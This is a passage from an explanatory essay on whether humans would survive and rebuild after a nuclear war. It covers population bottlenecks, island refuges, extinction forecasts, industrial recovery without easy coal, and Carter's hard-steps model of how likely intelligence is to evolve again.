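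So the reassuring figure of 1 in 3,000 means little by itself. The important question is whether anything could kill every group, and Rodriguez has good reasons to think few things could. Droughts and earthquakes are regional, diseases spread slowly when few people travel, and a nuclear winter would cool some places much less than others. Tropical seas would not freeze, so some people could still fish. An AI that hunted survivors would be an exception, because it could look for the groups that other dangers had missed.

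### How small a population can become

Even with plenty of food, a group that is too small can die out from inbreeding or chance. The minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to avoid this. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes, and in the interview she suggests about 300 could be enough.

Chance is most dangerous to the smallest groups. If a band of ten people raises six children, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all six are the same sex. The children would then have to find partners elsewhere.

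Inbreeding takes longer to do harm. Most people carry a few faulty genes that cause disease only in a child who inherits the same fault from both parents, and related parents are more likely to share one. In a population with N breeding individuals, the share of the original genetic variation left after t generations is about

(1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

A population that stayed at 10 people would keep 36 per cent of its genetic variation after 20 generations, or about 500 years. One that stayed at 100 would keep 90 per cent, and one that stayed at 1,000 would keep 99 per cent. But a population of 100 that grew by 2.2 per cent a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, would lose only about 1 per cent in total. Geneticists call a sharp fall in population a bottleneck, and a short one therefore does much less damage than a long one.

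N in this formula is the effective population size, which is usually well below the number of people alive because some people are too young or too old to have children, others never have any, and some families are much larger than others. If the effective size were a third of the total, an effective size of 1,000 would require about 3,000 people. The minimum depends on how long the population stays small and how much inherited disease it can bear. Falling below it raises the risk of extinction but does not make extinction certain.

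Rodriguez cites an estimate that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, such as Tay-Sachs, but their numbers grew rapidly. *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews* finds a much larger founding population, with an effective size of about 1,560 for some 20 generations, starting about 1,000 years ago. The Ashkenazi case is therefore good evidence that a population of that size can recover, but weaker evidence that a few hundred people could. The founders also lived among much larger populations with working farms and trade.

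Animals have come back from low numbers too. Hunters almost exterminated the northern elephant seal, and the best-fitting model in *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event* has a bottleneck lasting six generations. The smallest starting population among the recoveries Rodriguez mentions in the interview was forty tigers, but people gave them a lot of help.

### Did human ancestors nearly die out?

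A study published in 2023 seemed to show that human ancestors survived a very long bottleneck. According to Scientific American's *Human Ancestors Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago*, it found that their numbers fell by 98.7 per cent, to about 1,280 breeding individuals, and did not recover for 117,000 years. The researchers used a program called FitCoal to estimate past population sizes from mutations in more than 3,000 living people. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* explains that 1,280 is an effective population size, so more people than that were alive.

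Other geneticists doubt the result. One of them, Ragsdale, calls it "a bit of a stretch" to conclude that these ancestors were on the verge of extinction, in Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*. By the formula above, 117,000 years at 1,280 would leave only about a sixth of the original variation if no new mutations arose. People everywhere descend from the same distant ancestors, so a loss that large should have left traces in all of them. But the researchers found the bottleneck only in African genomes, according to IFLScience's *Did Humans Almost Go Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?*

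Cousins and Durvasula (2025) tested the model in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* and found that a version without the bottleneck fits the data better. An older analysis, *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, suggests a milder fall in effective population size about a million years ago, from 100,000 to 10,000.

The 2023 claim that a small population of our ancestors lasted for more than 100,000 years is weak evidence that a few survivors of a nuclear war could do the same. The claim is doubtful, and those ancestors, unlike most people today, had grown up finding their own food in the wild. Geneticists also can't study the populations that died out in similar conditions, because they left no descendants.

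### Islands as refuges

Islands are among the most promising places for groups to survive. Many are far from likely targets, the sea provides food when harvests fail, and infected travellers can arrive only by sea or air. Rodriguez names New Zealand, Tasmania and the Pacific islands, and adds Chile for its long coast. New Zealand has more than 5 million people and Iceland nearly 400,000. If 99% of each population died, more than 50,000 New Zealanders and nearly 4,000 Icelanders would be left, both well above her minimum of 100 to 1,000.

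The famine studies found that Australia and New Zealand would suffer less from reduced sunlight than most countries. Iceland has rich fisheries and makes its electricity from its own rivers and underground heat, but it belongs to NATO and lies in the far north, where the cooling would be severe. Radiation would be a smaller problem in the south. Australia has a single nuclear reactor, and Rodriguez points out that even the Chernobyl accident contaminated an area only about a fiftieth the size of Australia.

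Islands that import their fuel, machine parts and medicines would have only what was in their ports and warehouses when trade stopped. Tractors and fishing boats would stop when the diesel or spare parts ran out. People who needed imported insulin would be among the first to die. Farmers would have to go back to draught animals and hand tools, which few of them own. Seeds for cold-tolerant crops could be hard to get, because those crops often grow far from the places that would need them. More refugees might arrive by ship than the islands could feed. All this could kill most of the islanders and end modern life there, but it would cause extinction only if farming and fishing also failed almost completely.

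A few good refuges can protect humanity as well as hundreds of poor ones. If three islands each had a 7 per cent chance of losing everyone, for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing all three would be about 1 in 3,000. That is about the same as the chance of losing all 800 towns when each had a 99 per cent chance of dying out. This protection depends on the refuges being separate, so it would be much weaker if all the survivors lived in Australia and New Zealand, where a single war or epidemic might reach them all.

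### Conflict among survivors, and a second disaster

Rodriguez expects violence over scarce supplies, but thinks it would mostly subside once the remaining people had enough to live on. She doubts that conventional fighting could kill 800 million scattered people, since the Second World War killed about 75 million. In the interview she puts more weight on research showing that people usually cooperate after disasters. But that research covers events such as hurricanes and tsunamis, when victims can expect outside help, and she warns in her post that survivors of a collapse could not expect any.

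Readers of her post raised several objections. People also fight for power and revenge, and many would want revenge after a war that had killed billions. Two groups that both preferred peace might still attack because each feared the other would strike first. Survivors might also regain the use of nuclear or biological weapons before rebuilding laws, treaties or reliable chains of command. On this view, a partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one, because more of the weapons would still work.

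That last objection is the most persuasive. If countries held back half of their stockpiles, as the National Academies assumed, broken governments could still have thousands of warheads. But they would again aim them at enemies, and a second exchange would miss most remote communities. Fighting might do more harm by distracting people from planting crops while they still had food. That could cause extinction only if it happened nearly everywhere, including on islands with nobody nearby to fight.

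Rodriguez's percentages leave out the risk of a second catastrophe. In the interview she argues that an unrelated one, such as a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, would be very unlikely in the few years when survivors were weakest. The risk adds up over longer periods. If natural disasters had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of wiping out a reduced population, the chance over 2,000 years would be about 2 per cent. Disasters that follow from the war are more worrying because they would come early. For instance, an engineered disease might still be spreading among people already weakened by hunger.

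Another reader thought Rodriguez was too pessimistic. They thought a war could plausibly cause extinction only if future arsenals were much larger, with millions of nuclear weapons, many engineered diseases and billions of drones that hunted people down.

### What forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict the chances of various global disasters, in what it called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and 80 experts in different fields. The institute also surveyed the public. These are the median forecasts for nuclear weapons by 2100:

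| Group | More than 10% of people die within five years | Extinction | Extinction as a share of the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 7.24% | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% | 2.4% |
| Public | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The tournament counted any fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, so these figures include some outcomes from which humanity might recover. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that even a fall that large would be very hard to cause, because people in bunkers and on remote islands would probably survive both the explosions and the nuclear winter.

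The last column only roughly estimates the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would end in extinction, because it divides one median by another. For the superforecasters and nuclear experts, it falls within the 1 to 10 per cent that Rodriguez gives for her second case. But in that case 90 per cent of people die, and most wars that killed more than 10 per cent would kill far fewer than 90 per cent. The forecasters therefore seem somewhat more pessimistic than she is about what happens after a war.

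Nuclear experts put the probability of mass death at twice the superforecasters' figure, but the probability of extinction at more than seven times theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Only 13 nuclear experts took part, so another panel could easily have produced a different median.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument between specialists and superforecasters did not materially change either side's views. Their records do not settle the disagreement either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters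 get right and wrong* found that both groups, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated progress in AI. In any case, accuracy over three years is weak evidence of skill at predicting something that has never happened.

Earlier estimates vary even more. A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a 1 per cent chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100. Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120, a broader category than extinction, at 0.1 per cent. A 2015 estimate by Pamlin and Armstrong was 0.005 per cent.

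Grilo combined Rodriguez's probabilities with predictions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and calculated a 0.3 per cent chance of extinction from nuclear war this century. About a sixth of that comes from futures in which nuclear weapons kill fewer than 10 per cent of people. Those futures include a century with no nuclear war, so that sixth is an error in the method. Without it, the chance is about 0.25 per cent, and two-thirds of that comes from wars that kill more than 95 per cent of people, a larger share than died in the worst famine Xia and colleagues modelled.

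## Whether survivors could rebuild an industrial civilisation

Humanity would probably survive a nuclear war, but survival could mean anything from a damaged modern economy to scattered villages without electricity. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that writers on the subject rarely define recovery, and defines it as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. To recover, people would have to keep or regain farming, then industry, and then a technological society with tolerable institutions. The evidence that they could do so is fairly good for farming, mixed for industry and thin for institutions.

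Published estimates of recovery time usually start from a hunter-gatherer society. Most nuclear wars would cause a much less severe collapse, since many farmers would survive even the worst famine that Xia and colleagues modelled.

### Farming

The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), both expect that survivors could rebuild. They argue partly that farming and civilisation arose independently in several parts of the world, so neither can have depended on a single lucky accident. In a draft essay on whether progress would stall after a collapse, Rodriguez notes that the separate beginnings of farming fell within about 5,000 years of one another, after the last glacial period ended 11,700 years ago. The leading explanation is that farming needed a mild, steady climate. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse*,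 finds the independent origins less reassuring, because modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years and farmed for only a small part of that time, so the step may be rare.

Survivors would have a large head start over the first farmers. In the Near East, about 2,000 years passed between the first attempts at farming and established agriculture, and people spent much of that time turning wild plants into the crops that survivors would inherit. Rodriguez thinks that with crop rotation, simple machinery, and fertiliser from manure, wood ash and crushed bones, one farmworker could feed five other people. Many commercial seeds are hybrids that do not breed true, so growers would need older varieties, which seed banks store and many poorer farmers still plant.

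The soot from a nuclear war would clear within a couple of decades, but the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and has since become less optimistic, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for a very long time. MacAskill worries less, and finds it hard to see how even seven to ten degrees of warming could lead directly to collapse (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*). But survivors with hand tools could do much less than a rich civilisation can to move food around the world or breed new crops.

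### Hiroshima, the Black Death and older collapses

People often cite Hiroshima as an example of quick recovery. The atomic bomb killed about a third of the population and wrecked 90 per cent of the buildings. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that trains were running by about the second day, water pumps were working again within days, and surviving homes had electricity within about a month.

Hiroshima, though, could get workers, spare parts and food from Japanese towns that the bomb had not touched. After a worldwide war, there might be no such towns within reach. Hiroshima is better evidence of how survivors behave, because people who had just lived through a nuclear attack went back to work almost at once.

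Medieval Europe recovered from the Black Death without help from an undamaged outside world. The plague killed between 23 and 60 per cent of Europeans, yet states, towns and trade continued, and the population recovered over roughly two centuries. But the plague left barns, ploughs and oxen in place, so each survivor had more land and tools than before. Most Europeans were also already farmers, whereas in a rich country today only a few per cent of workers farm, and they depend on diesel and bought fertiliser.

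Jehn describes an archaeological study by Riris and colleagues, who used radiocarbon dates to trace populations in many regions over 30,000 years. Most declines lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted 2,000. Societies that had suffered frequent declines recovered faster, which suggests that the modern world, having had few, may recover more slowly. The declines were also regional, so people from elsewhere could move in.

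Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that ancient collapses are a poor guide to a modern one. When an early state fell, most of its subjects already knew how to feed themselves, and some lived better without its taxes and wars. People today depend on distant suppliers for food, water and medicine, and a failing modern state could still have nuclear weapons. Kemp's argument applies most strongly to cities in rich countries and less to subsistence farmers.

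### Would there be a second industrial revolution?

Farming began many times, but industrialisation began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread from there. This might mean that industrialisation needed a rare combination of conditions. Rodriguez replies that there would be only one industrial revolution in a connected world anyway, because other countries would copy the first before they could start their own.

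Historians disagree about how close earlier societies came to an industrial revolution. Rome had growing trade, rising demand for consumer goods and legal protection for property. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960 to 1127) had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Some scholars think an industrial revolution needed only a large enough market, and that Rome and China were unlucky. Others think it also needed abundant natural resources, or a culture and institutions that rewarded invention. One popular theory is that Britain industrialised because wages were high and energy was cheap, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines. After a nuclear war, labour would be scarce again, but energy might not be cheap.

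Survivors would have an advantage over the Romans and the British because they would already know that engines, vaccines and electric motors are possible. Jehn points out that lack of an idea often holds back invention more than lack of materials. For example, Europeans could have built wheelbarrows long before they did.

Survivors could also start from scrap. Toolmakers took 200 to 300 years to perfect the precise metal screw, which machines need to cut other accurate parts, but a survivor could take one from an abandoned workshop. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. But Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites made a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself, and it worked for only thirty seconds.

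### The coal that is left

The main physical objection is that people have already burned the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. Dartnell (2015), in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, asks whether a society could industrialise without them. Electricity is the easier part, and Dartnell thinks people could attach generators to windmills and waterwheels and run electric trains and trams. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted a generator. That could light a village, though it is little more than the 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year that support one European's present way of life, counting all forms of energy. Old solar panels would help for a while, but Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, quotes Dartnell's figure that they lose about 1 per cent of their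 output each year, which would halve it after about 70 years.

Heat is harder to replace, because iron, cement, brick and glass all need very hot furnaces, and mirrors that concentrate sunlight struggle to match a blast furnace. England's history shows how much fuel this takes. According to *The rise of coal* (Warde, 2025), the English were using about ten times as much coal as wood by 1800, when trees covered about a tenth of the country. Replacing the coal with firewood would have required covering all of England with carefully managed trees.

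Other assumptions give a smaller area. Dartnell estimates that a hectare of coppice, woodland cut and left to regrow from the stumps, provides as much energy in a year as 5 to 10 tonnes of coal. Britain mined roughly 15 million tonnes in 1800, so 1.5 to 3 million hectares, up to a quarter of England, would have supplied the same energy. Old woods grew more slowly than Dartnell assumes, so the area needed probably lies between the two estimates. Either way, the trees would compete with crops for land, which is Dartnell's main worry. That competition would be mild at first, because a war that killed most people would leave much farmland empty, but it would increase as the population grew.

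Warde also argues that the English turned to coal because it was cheaper to dig and move, not because they ran out of wood. This suggests that industry could begin with a worse fuel, but more slowly. The first steam engines would be impractical, since they wasted so much fuel that they were profitable only beside a coal mine, but survivors who still had drawings of later engines could skip that stage.

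A good deal of coal remains. Rodriguez gives the example of North Antelope Rochelle, an American surface mine that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. She was too hopeful when she said in the interview that people could dig such coal with a shovel, because miners there use explosives and huge machines to strip away tens of metres of rock. The coal is also not the kind used to make coke, the fuel of modern blast furnaces. Australia is a better example, because it is one of the most likely refuges and has large open mines with coking coal.

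The world has about a trillion tonnes of coal that present methods could extract profitably. Even if survivors could reach only 1 per cent of that, they could mine at Britain's 1850 rate for about 200 years. Coal depletion is therefore a weak objection to recovery from a war in the near future, but it becomes stronger over time because the world burns about 9 billion tonnes a year and mines the easiest coal first. MacAskill, who recommended Dartnell's essay in 2022, was optimistic about recovery except in a world that had used up its fossil fuels.

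### How much woodland a tonne of iron needs

Brazil shows that a modern industry can make iron without coal. Its furnaces burn charcoal, which workers make by heating wood with very little air, and Oliveira, Julio and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Recovery of Gases from Charcoal Production*, report that charcoal supplies 24 per cent of the country's pig iron, the crude metal from a blast furnace. Nogueira, Coelho and Uhlig, in *Sustainable charcoal production in Brazil*, give the typical quantities. A tonne of pig iron takes 2.9 cubic metres of charcoal, and a cubic metre of stacked wood makes about half a cubic metre of charcoal, so each tonne of iron needs

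2.9 ÷ 0.5 = 5.8 cubic metres of stacked wood.

The area of forest needed to make a tonne of iron every year, without shrinking the forest, is the wood used per tonne divided by the wood a hectare grows each year. Ordinary temperate woodland might grow 10 stacked cubic metres per hectare a year, and a good eucalyptus plantation about 50. In the 1780s, Oley Furnace in Pennsylvania needed far more wood for each tonne of iron.

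| Furnace and woodland | Wood per tonne of iron (m³) | Yearly growth per hectare (m³) | Woodland for one tonne a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1783 | 37 | 10 | 3.7 hectares |
| Brazilian methods, temperate woodland | 5.8 | 10 | 0.6 hectares |
| Brazilian methods, eucalyptus | 5.8 | 50 | 0.1 hectares |

Better methods can reduce the land needed to grow wood for charcoal as much as better trees can. Britain made about 200,000 tonnes of iron in 1800, and less than 1 per cent of England's area could have supplied the wood for this with Brazilian methods. Today's world output of about 1.3 billion tonnes would need some 750 million hectares of temperate woodland, more than twice the area of India. Charcoal could therefore support an early industrial society but not one on the present scale. Survivors could also melt down scrap for generations, so making iron would probably be a smaller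 problem than producing heat for everything else.

Brazil's experience is less reassuring about how people would treat the forests. In 2005 more than half of its charcoal came from native forest, and Ackerman and Almeida (1990) had already found that industry in the state of Minas Gerais was using wood far faster than it grew back. Nogueira and colleagues also describe slavery and child labour at some charcoal works. Survivors could copy the usual brick kilns, which have hardly changed in a century, but Brazilian producers have hauled charcoal as far as 1,000 kilometres to the furnaces, which would be difficult without diesel. A partial substitute is gas made from wood chips, which can burn in an engine. *Wood Gasification In Catastrophes* describes a 2004 Ford Falcon that its researchers modified to chip wood and generate a steady 20 kilowatts. The chips contained 3.7 times the energy it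 took to make them.

### How skills disappear

Fuel and scrap would be of little use to survivors who had forgotten how to use them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an influential model of how societies lose skills, based on Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its few thousand people later had simpler tools than the mainlanders.

In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but learners vary, by an amount β, and occasionally one surpasses the master. A larger group is more likely to include such a person. If N people learn from one another, the average skill changes in each generation by

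−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore declines if the population is smaller than

N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

In an example with invented values, a skill for which α is 8 times β needs about 1,700 people to sustain it, and a harder one, for which α is 12 times β, needs about 91,000. Villages of 5,000 that lost touch with one another would keep the easier skill but gradually lose the harder one, even if millions of people survived. Trade and travel between survivors would therefore matter as much as their number.

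Critics dispute both the model and the history. Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they got their food, so having simple tools need not mean they had lost skills. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that people in small societies learn mostly from relatives rather than from the best expert available, and that the archaeological record does not show that population size drives complexity. The claim that some Tasmanians lost the ability to make fire, which Rodriguez repeated in the interview, rests on doubtful colonial reports. The model is still a useful warning about difficult skills that people learn by watching.

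Writing should slow the loss of knowledge, because a book does not get worse each time someone reads it. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. Books rot within years in humid places, but about 80,000 libraries are in very dry countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. After watching the first nuclear test in 1945, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked his librarian about microfilming the most important books and burying copies around the country. They planned for 500,000 volumes but dropped the idea, partly because university towns would probably escape attack.

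A written description is not always enough to reproduce a technology. Rodriguez notes that builders lost the secret of Roman concrete for centuries even though the Pantheon was still standing, and she suggests that books would have prevented the loss. But the Roman architect Vitruvius had described the material in a book that survived. Cold War spies obtained missile blueprints, but their own engineers could not build working missiles from them. Japan did better after 1868, when it sent people abroad to study foreign industry and brought machines home to take apart. It could also hire foreign teachers, which survivors could not do.

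### Institutions and values

Industry also needs courts, schools, money and enough peace for people to make long-term investments. Rodriguez expects many institutions to survive, because customs and religions have often outlasted the technology of their time. That is plausible for languages and faiths, but less so for central banks or universities, which need surplus food to support their staff.

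Survivors of a war started by machines might not want modern technology back. Rodriguez doubts that this would stop a recovery, because every group on Earth would have to reject the technology, and any group that accepted it would grow richer and stronger. People would be more likely to ban particular technologies, such as nuclear weapons or AI, and keep others, such as tractors.

A harsher society seems a more realistic danger than a technologically backward one. *Metacrisis Salon #9*, a summary of a talk by Kemp, lists three conditions that he thinks have sustained domination throughout history: resources that rulers can loot, weapons they can monopolise, and land that people cannot easily leave. A nuclear famine could create all three, with guarded grain stores, leftover weapons and a few habitable regions surrounded by hungry ones.

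In *Irrecoverable collapse*, an online discussion, one contributor fears that a collapse could lead to global totalitarianism or worse values in later AI systems. Another replies that a world government would need advanced technology, so the collapse would already be over by the time one formed. The reply is correct but does not remove the danger, because the famine might have shaped the politics of the people who rebuilt that technology. Haydn Belfield, in work on collapse and recovery, and Seth Baum and colleagues, in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), also take this longer view and consider how a society can recover its technology but still have lost something important.

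### How long it might take

Rodriguez starts from a guess that industry would appear about 10,000 years after farming on average, or 90,000 years if Britain's industrial revolution was very lucky. She then estimates how much each feature of a post-war world would speed up or slow down recovery, with figures below 1 meaning slower recovery.

| Influence | Lowest multiplier | Highest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
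| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions and values | 5 | 10 |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All multiplied together | 2.7 | 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives her main estimate of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 gives 1,000 to 33,000. Most of the speed-up comes from the row for institutions, which she calls very speculative. Without that row, the main estimate would be about 1,100 to 18,400 years, so recovery could take longer than the original development. The coal debate affects only the first row, so resolving it would leave most of the uncertainty.

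Jehn estimates that survivors starting without farming would take about 5,000 years to rebuild an industrial civilisation, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He adds up the typical lengths of historical periods, allowing about 2,000 years to establish farming and 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial state, a figure that Wand and Hoyer derived from 23 regional histories. He allows another 500 years to industrialise, based on how long countries took to move workers off the land. China made much of that shift in about 50 years, but it could borrow from countries that were already industrial. Survivors who kept farming, writing and towns would only have to industrialise, so on Jehn's figures they might need a few centuries. One reader of Rodriguez's draft expected that after most collapses people would have twentieth-century technology within ten years.

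Regrowing the population need not delay recovery for long. At the record rate of 2.2 per cent a year, numbers rise tenfold in about a century. Rodriguez's slower case is 1 per cent a year, which would take about 230 years. She describes this as the pace of early farmers, but it is far too fast for them. World population grew by only about 0.05 per cent a year between AD 1 and 1700, and at that rate a tenfold rise would take 4,600 years. Survivors should grow in number faster than that because they would have empty land and knowledge of hygiene, provided they also had enough food and wanted large families.

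Even a slow recovery would probably finish before a natural disaster killed everyone. Rodriguez cites an estimate that puts the risk of such a disaster below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 4 per cent over 33,000 years.

### Another collapse

A recovered civilisation could build nuclear weapons again and have another war. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that certain kinds of complexity make societies fragile, in which case a faithful copy of the modern world would inherit its weaknesses. If r is the chance of recovering from each collapse, and p is the chance that a recovered civilisation collapses again, the chance of eventually achieving a lasting recovery is

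r × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p × r)

If r is 90 per cent and p is 50 per cent, the result is 82 per cent. If p is 80 per cent instead, it falls to 64 per cent.

The formula assumes every restart is as easy as the first, but *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* considers whether each might be harder, as resources and inherited knowledge run out. Suppose r falls from 90 per cent after the first collapse to 60 per cent after the second, 30 per cent after the third and zero after that. The chance of lasting recovery then drops to 61 per cent if p is 50 per cent, and to 29 per cent if p is 80 per cent. Rodriguez thinks there is enough fossil fuel for at least one more attempt and perhaps several. But burning two or three times as much coal as people have burned so far would cause severe warming, so a second industrial revolution that relied on coal could cause the next collapse.

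## If humans died out, would life and intelligence return?

Humans could die out if every attempt at rebuilding failed, or if a war left too few people to try. Many other species would outlive them, and some would be clever. It is much less clear whether any would build a technological civilisation before the Earth became too hot or too short of oxygen for large animals. The best-known argument on the subject, Brandon Carter's theory of hard steps, suggests that intelligence is rare in the universe, but it is little help in judging whether intelligence would return on Earth.

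### Why a nuclear war could not sterilise the Earth

*The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017) examines what it would take to kill everything on a planet like the Earth, including tardigrades, which are microscopic eight-legged animals. It concludes that the oceans would have to boil. Water blocks radiation so well that a burst strong enough to kill tardigrades on the sea floor would boil the water above them first.

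Warming the oceans by 1 °C takes about 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules. Even if every warhead in the world were a one-megaton bomb, together they would release only about 5 × 10¹⁹ joules, enough to warm the oceans by a hundred-thousandth of a degree. Sloan and colleagues accept that a smaller event might set off runaway warming, which could cut the energy needed to boil the oceans about a hundredfold. That would still be about 100,000 times more energy than the arsenals could release.

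The asteroid that hit Mexico 66 million years ago is a more useful comparison, because it darkened the sky as a nuclear war might. A common estimate of its energy is 100 million megatons, some 8,000 times that of the imaginary arsenal above. Estimates of the soot vary widely, but one is 15,000 Tg, a hundred times the amount in the largest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled. About three-quarters of species died out. Sloan and colleagues note that the only land animals heavier than 25 kilograms to survive were a few cold-blooded ones. But around 90 per cent of bony fish species and some small mammals survived, including the ancestors of humans.

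Radiation would not wipe out the remaining life. Some tardigrades survive more than 5,000 grays, about a thousand times the dose that kills a person. Experiments suggest that they become sterile at about 1,000 grays, which matters more for a species' survival, but no fallout would come close to that dose over the whole planet. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* can also survive about 5,000 grays and repair its broken DNA.

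Cockroaches are popularly expected to outlast people after a nuclear war, and they do tolerate much more radiation. This is probably because their cells divide mainly around the time they moult, and dividing cells are the most vulnerable. Their tolerance is not unusual for insects. Commonly quoted lethal doses are about 64 grays for the German cockroach, 640 for fruit flies and 1,800 for a small parasitic wasp. Even very heavy fallout would deliver only about 40 grays in six months, so many cockroaches would survive it. Cold would be a greater threat to the German cockroach, which lives almost entirely in people's buildings and would lose the heating.

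The land around Chernobyl shows how large animals fare in a contaminated area after people leave. Decades after the 1986 accident, surveys on the Belarusian side of the exclusion zone found about as many elk, deer and wild boar as in uncontaminated reserves nearby, and more than seven times as many wolves. Many large mammals seem to have gained more from the absence of hunters and farmers than they lost to radiation. The radiation did kill the pines closest to the reactor, and the biologists Anders Møller and Timothy Mousseau have reported fewer birds and insects in the most contaminated spots, though other researchers dispute their results. Chernobyl had no nuclear winter, so it is evidence only about fallout.

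Damage to the ozone layer would also expose wildlife to extra ultraviolet light. In *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026) considered a worse case, in which a flash of gamma rays from a distant star removes more than 90 per cent of the ozone for up to a decade. They expect a mass extinction on the surface. But water and soil would shield animals in the sea and in burrows, and nocturnal animals would avoid the sunlight, as the ancestors of mammals did for most of the age of the dinosaurs. They estimate that if the flash killed every species active by day, evolution would need around 100 million years to make up the loss.

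### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out the odd coincidence that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. Evolution and the burning of hydrogen in a star are separate processes, with no obvious reason to take similar amounts of time. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, people should find themselves on a much younger planet. If it usually took far longer than a star lasts, most planets would never have it, but any intelligent beings that did exist would still have evolved before their star failed, and probably fairly late. Carter thought this second possibility best explained the coincidence.

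On this theory, intelligence depends on one or more hard steps, which are evolutionary changes so unlikely that each would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row. Someone who throws hundreds of times will almost certainly manage it, but the chance in a dozen throws is about 24 per cent.

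The mathematics is short. If a step happens at a low average rate λ, the chance that it happens within a time t is about λt. The chance of completing n such steps in order within that time is therefore proportional to tⁿ. Now consider only the rare planets that complete all n within the habitable time T. On those planets the steps fall at random, like n points scattered along a line, and n points divide a line into n + 1 gaps of equal average length:

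average gap = T ÷ (n + 1)

If five steps occur in 5.5 billion years, they divide that time into six gaps averaging about 0.9 billion years each. The last gap runs from the arrival of intelligence to the end of the habitable period, so intelligence should appear, on average, about 0.9 billion years before the end.

The formula no longer contains the rates, so a step that would normally take 20 billion years has the same average gap as one that would normally take 20 trillion. This is because the calculation includes only planets where the step happened. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), researchers have used the same model since 1953 to describe the appearance of cancer, which can require several rare mutations.

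The fossil record fits the prediction of even spacing fairly well, as even critics of the theory grant. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) list the most popular candidates for hard steps as the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years.

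### How long complex life has left

The Sun is slowly getting brighter. As the Earth warms, rainwater reacts faster with rock and removes carbon dioxide from the air, which limits the warming but may eventually starve plants. If the reaction responds only weakly to temperature, carbon dioxide stays higher and plants die of heat instead. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) simulated both cases with a three-dimensional climate model and found that plants could survive another 1.35 to 1.87 billion years. In 1982, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield had estimated only 100 million years.

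Animals also need oxygen. In *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, Ozaki and Reinhard (2021) ran a simpler model thousands of times with different assumptions about volcanoes, erosion and living things. In these runs, oxygen stayed above 1 per cent of its present level for another 1.08 billion years on average, give or take 0.14 billion, and then fell abruptly.

In Carter's model, the time intelligence took to appear covers n gaps and the time left covers one, so dividing the time taken by the time left gives a rough value for n. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) takes 4.4 billion years as the time taken.

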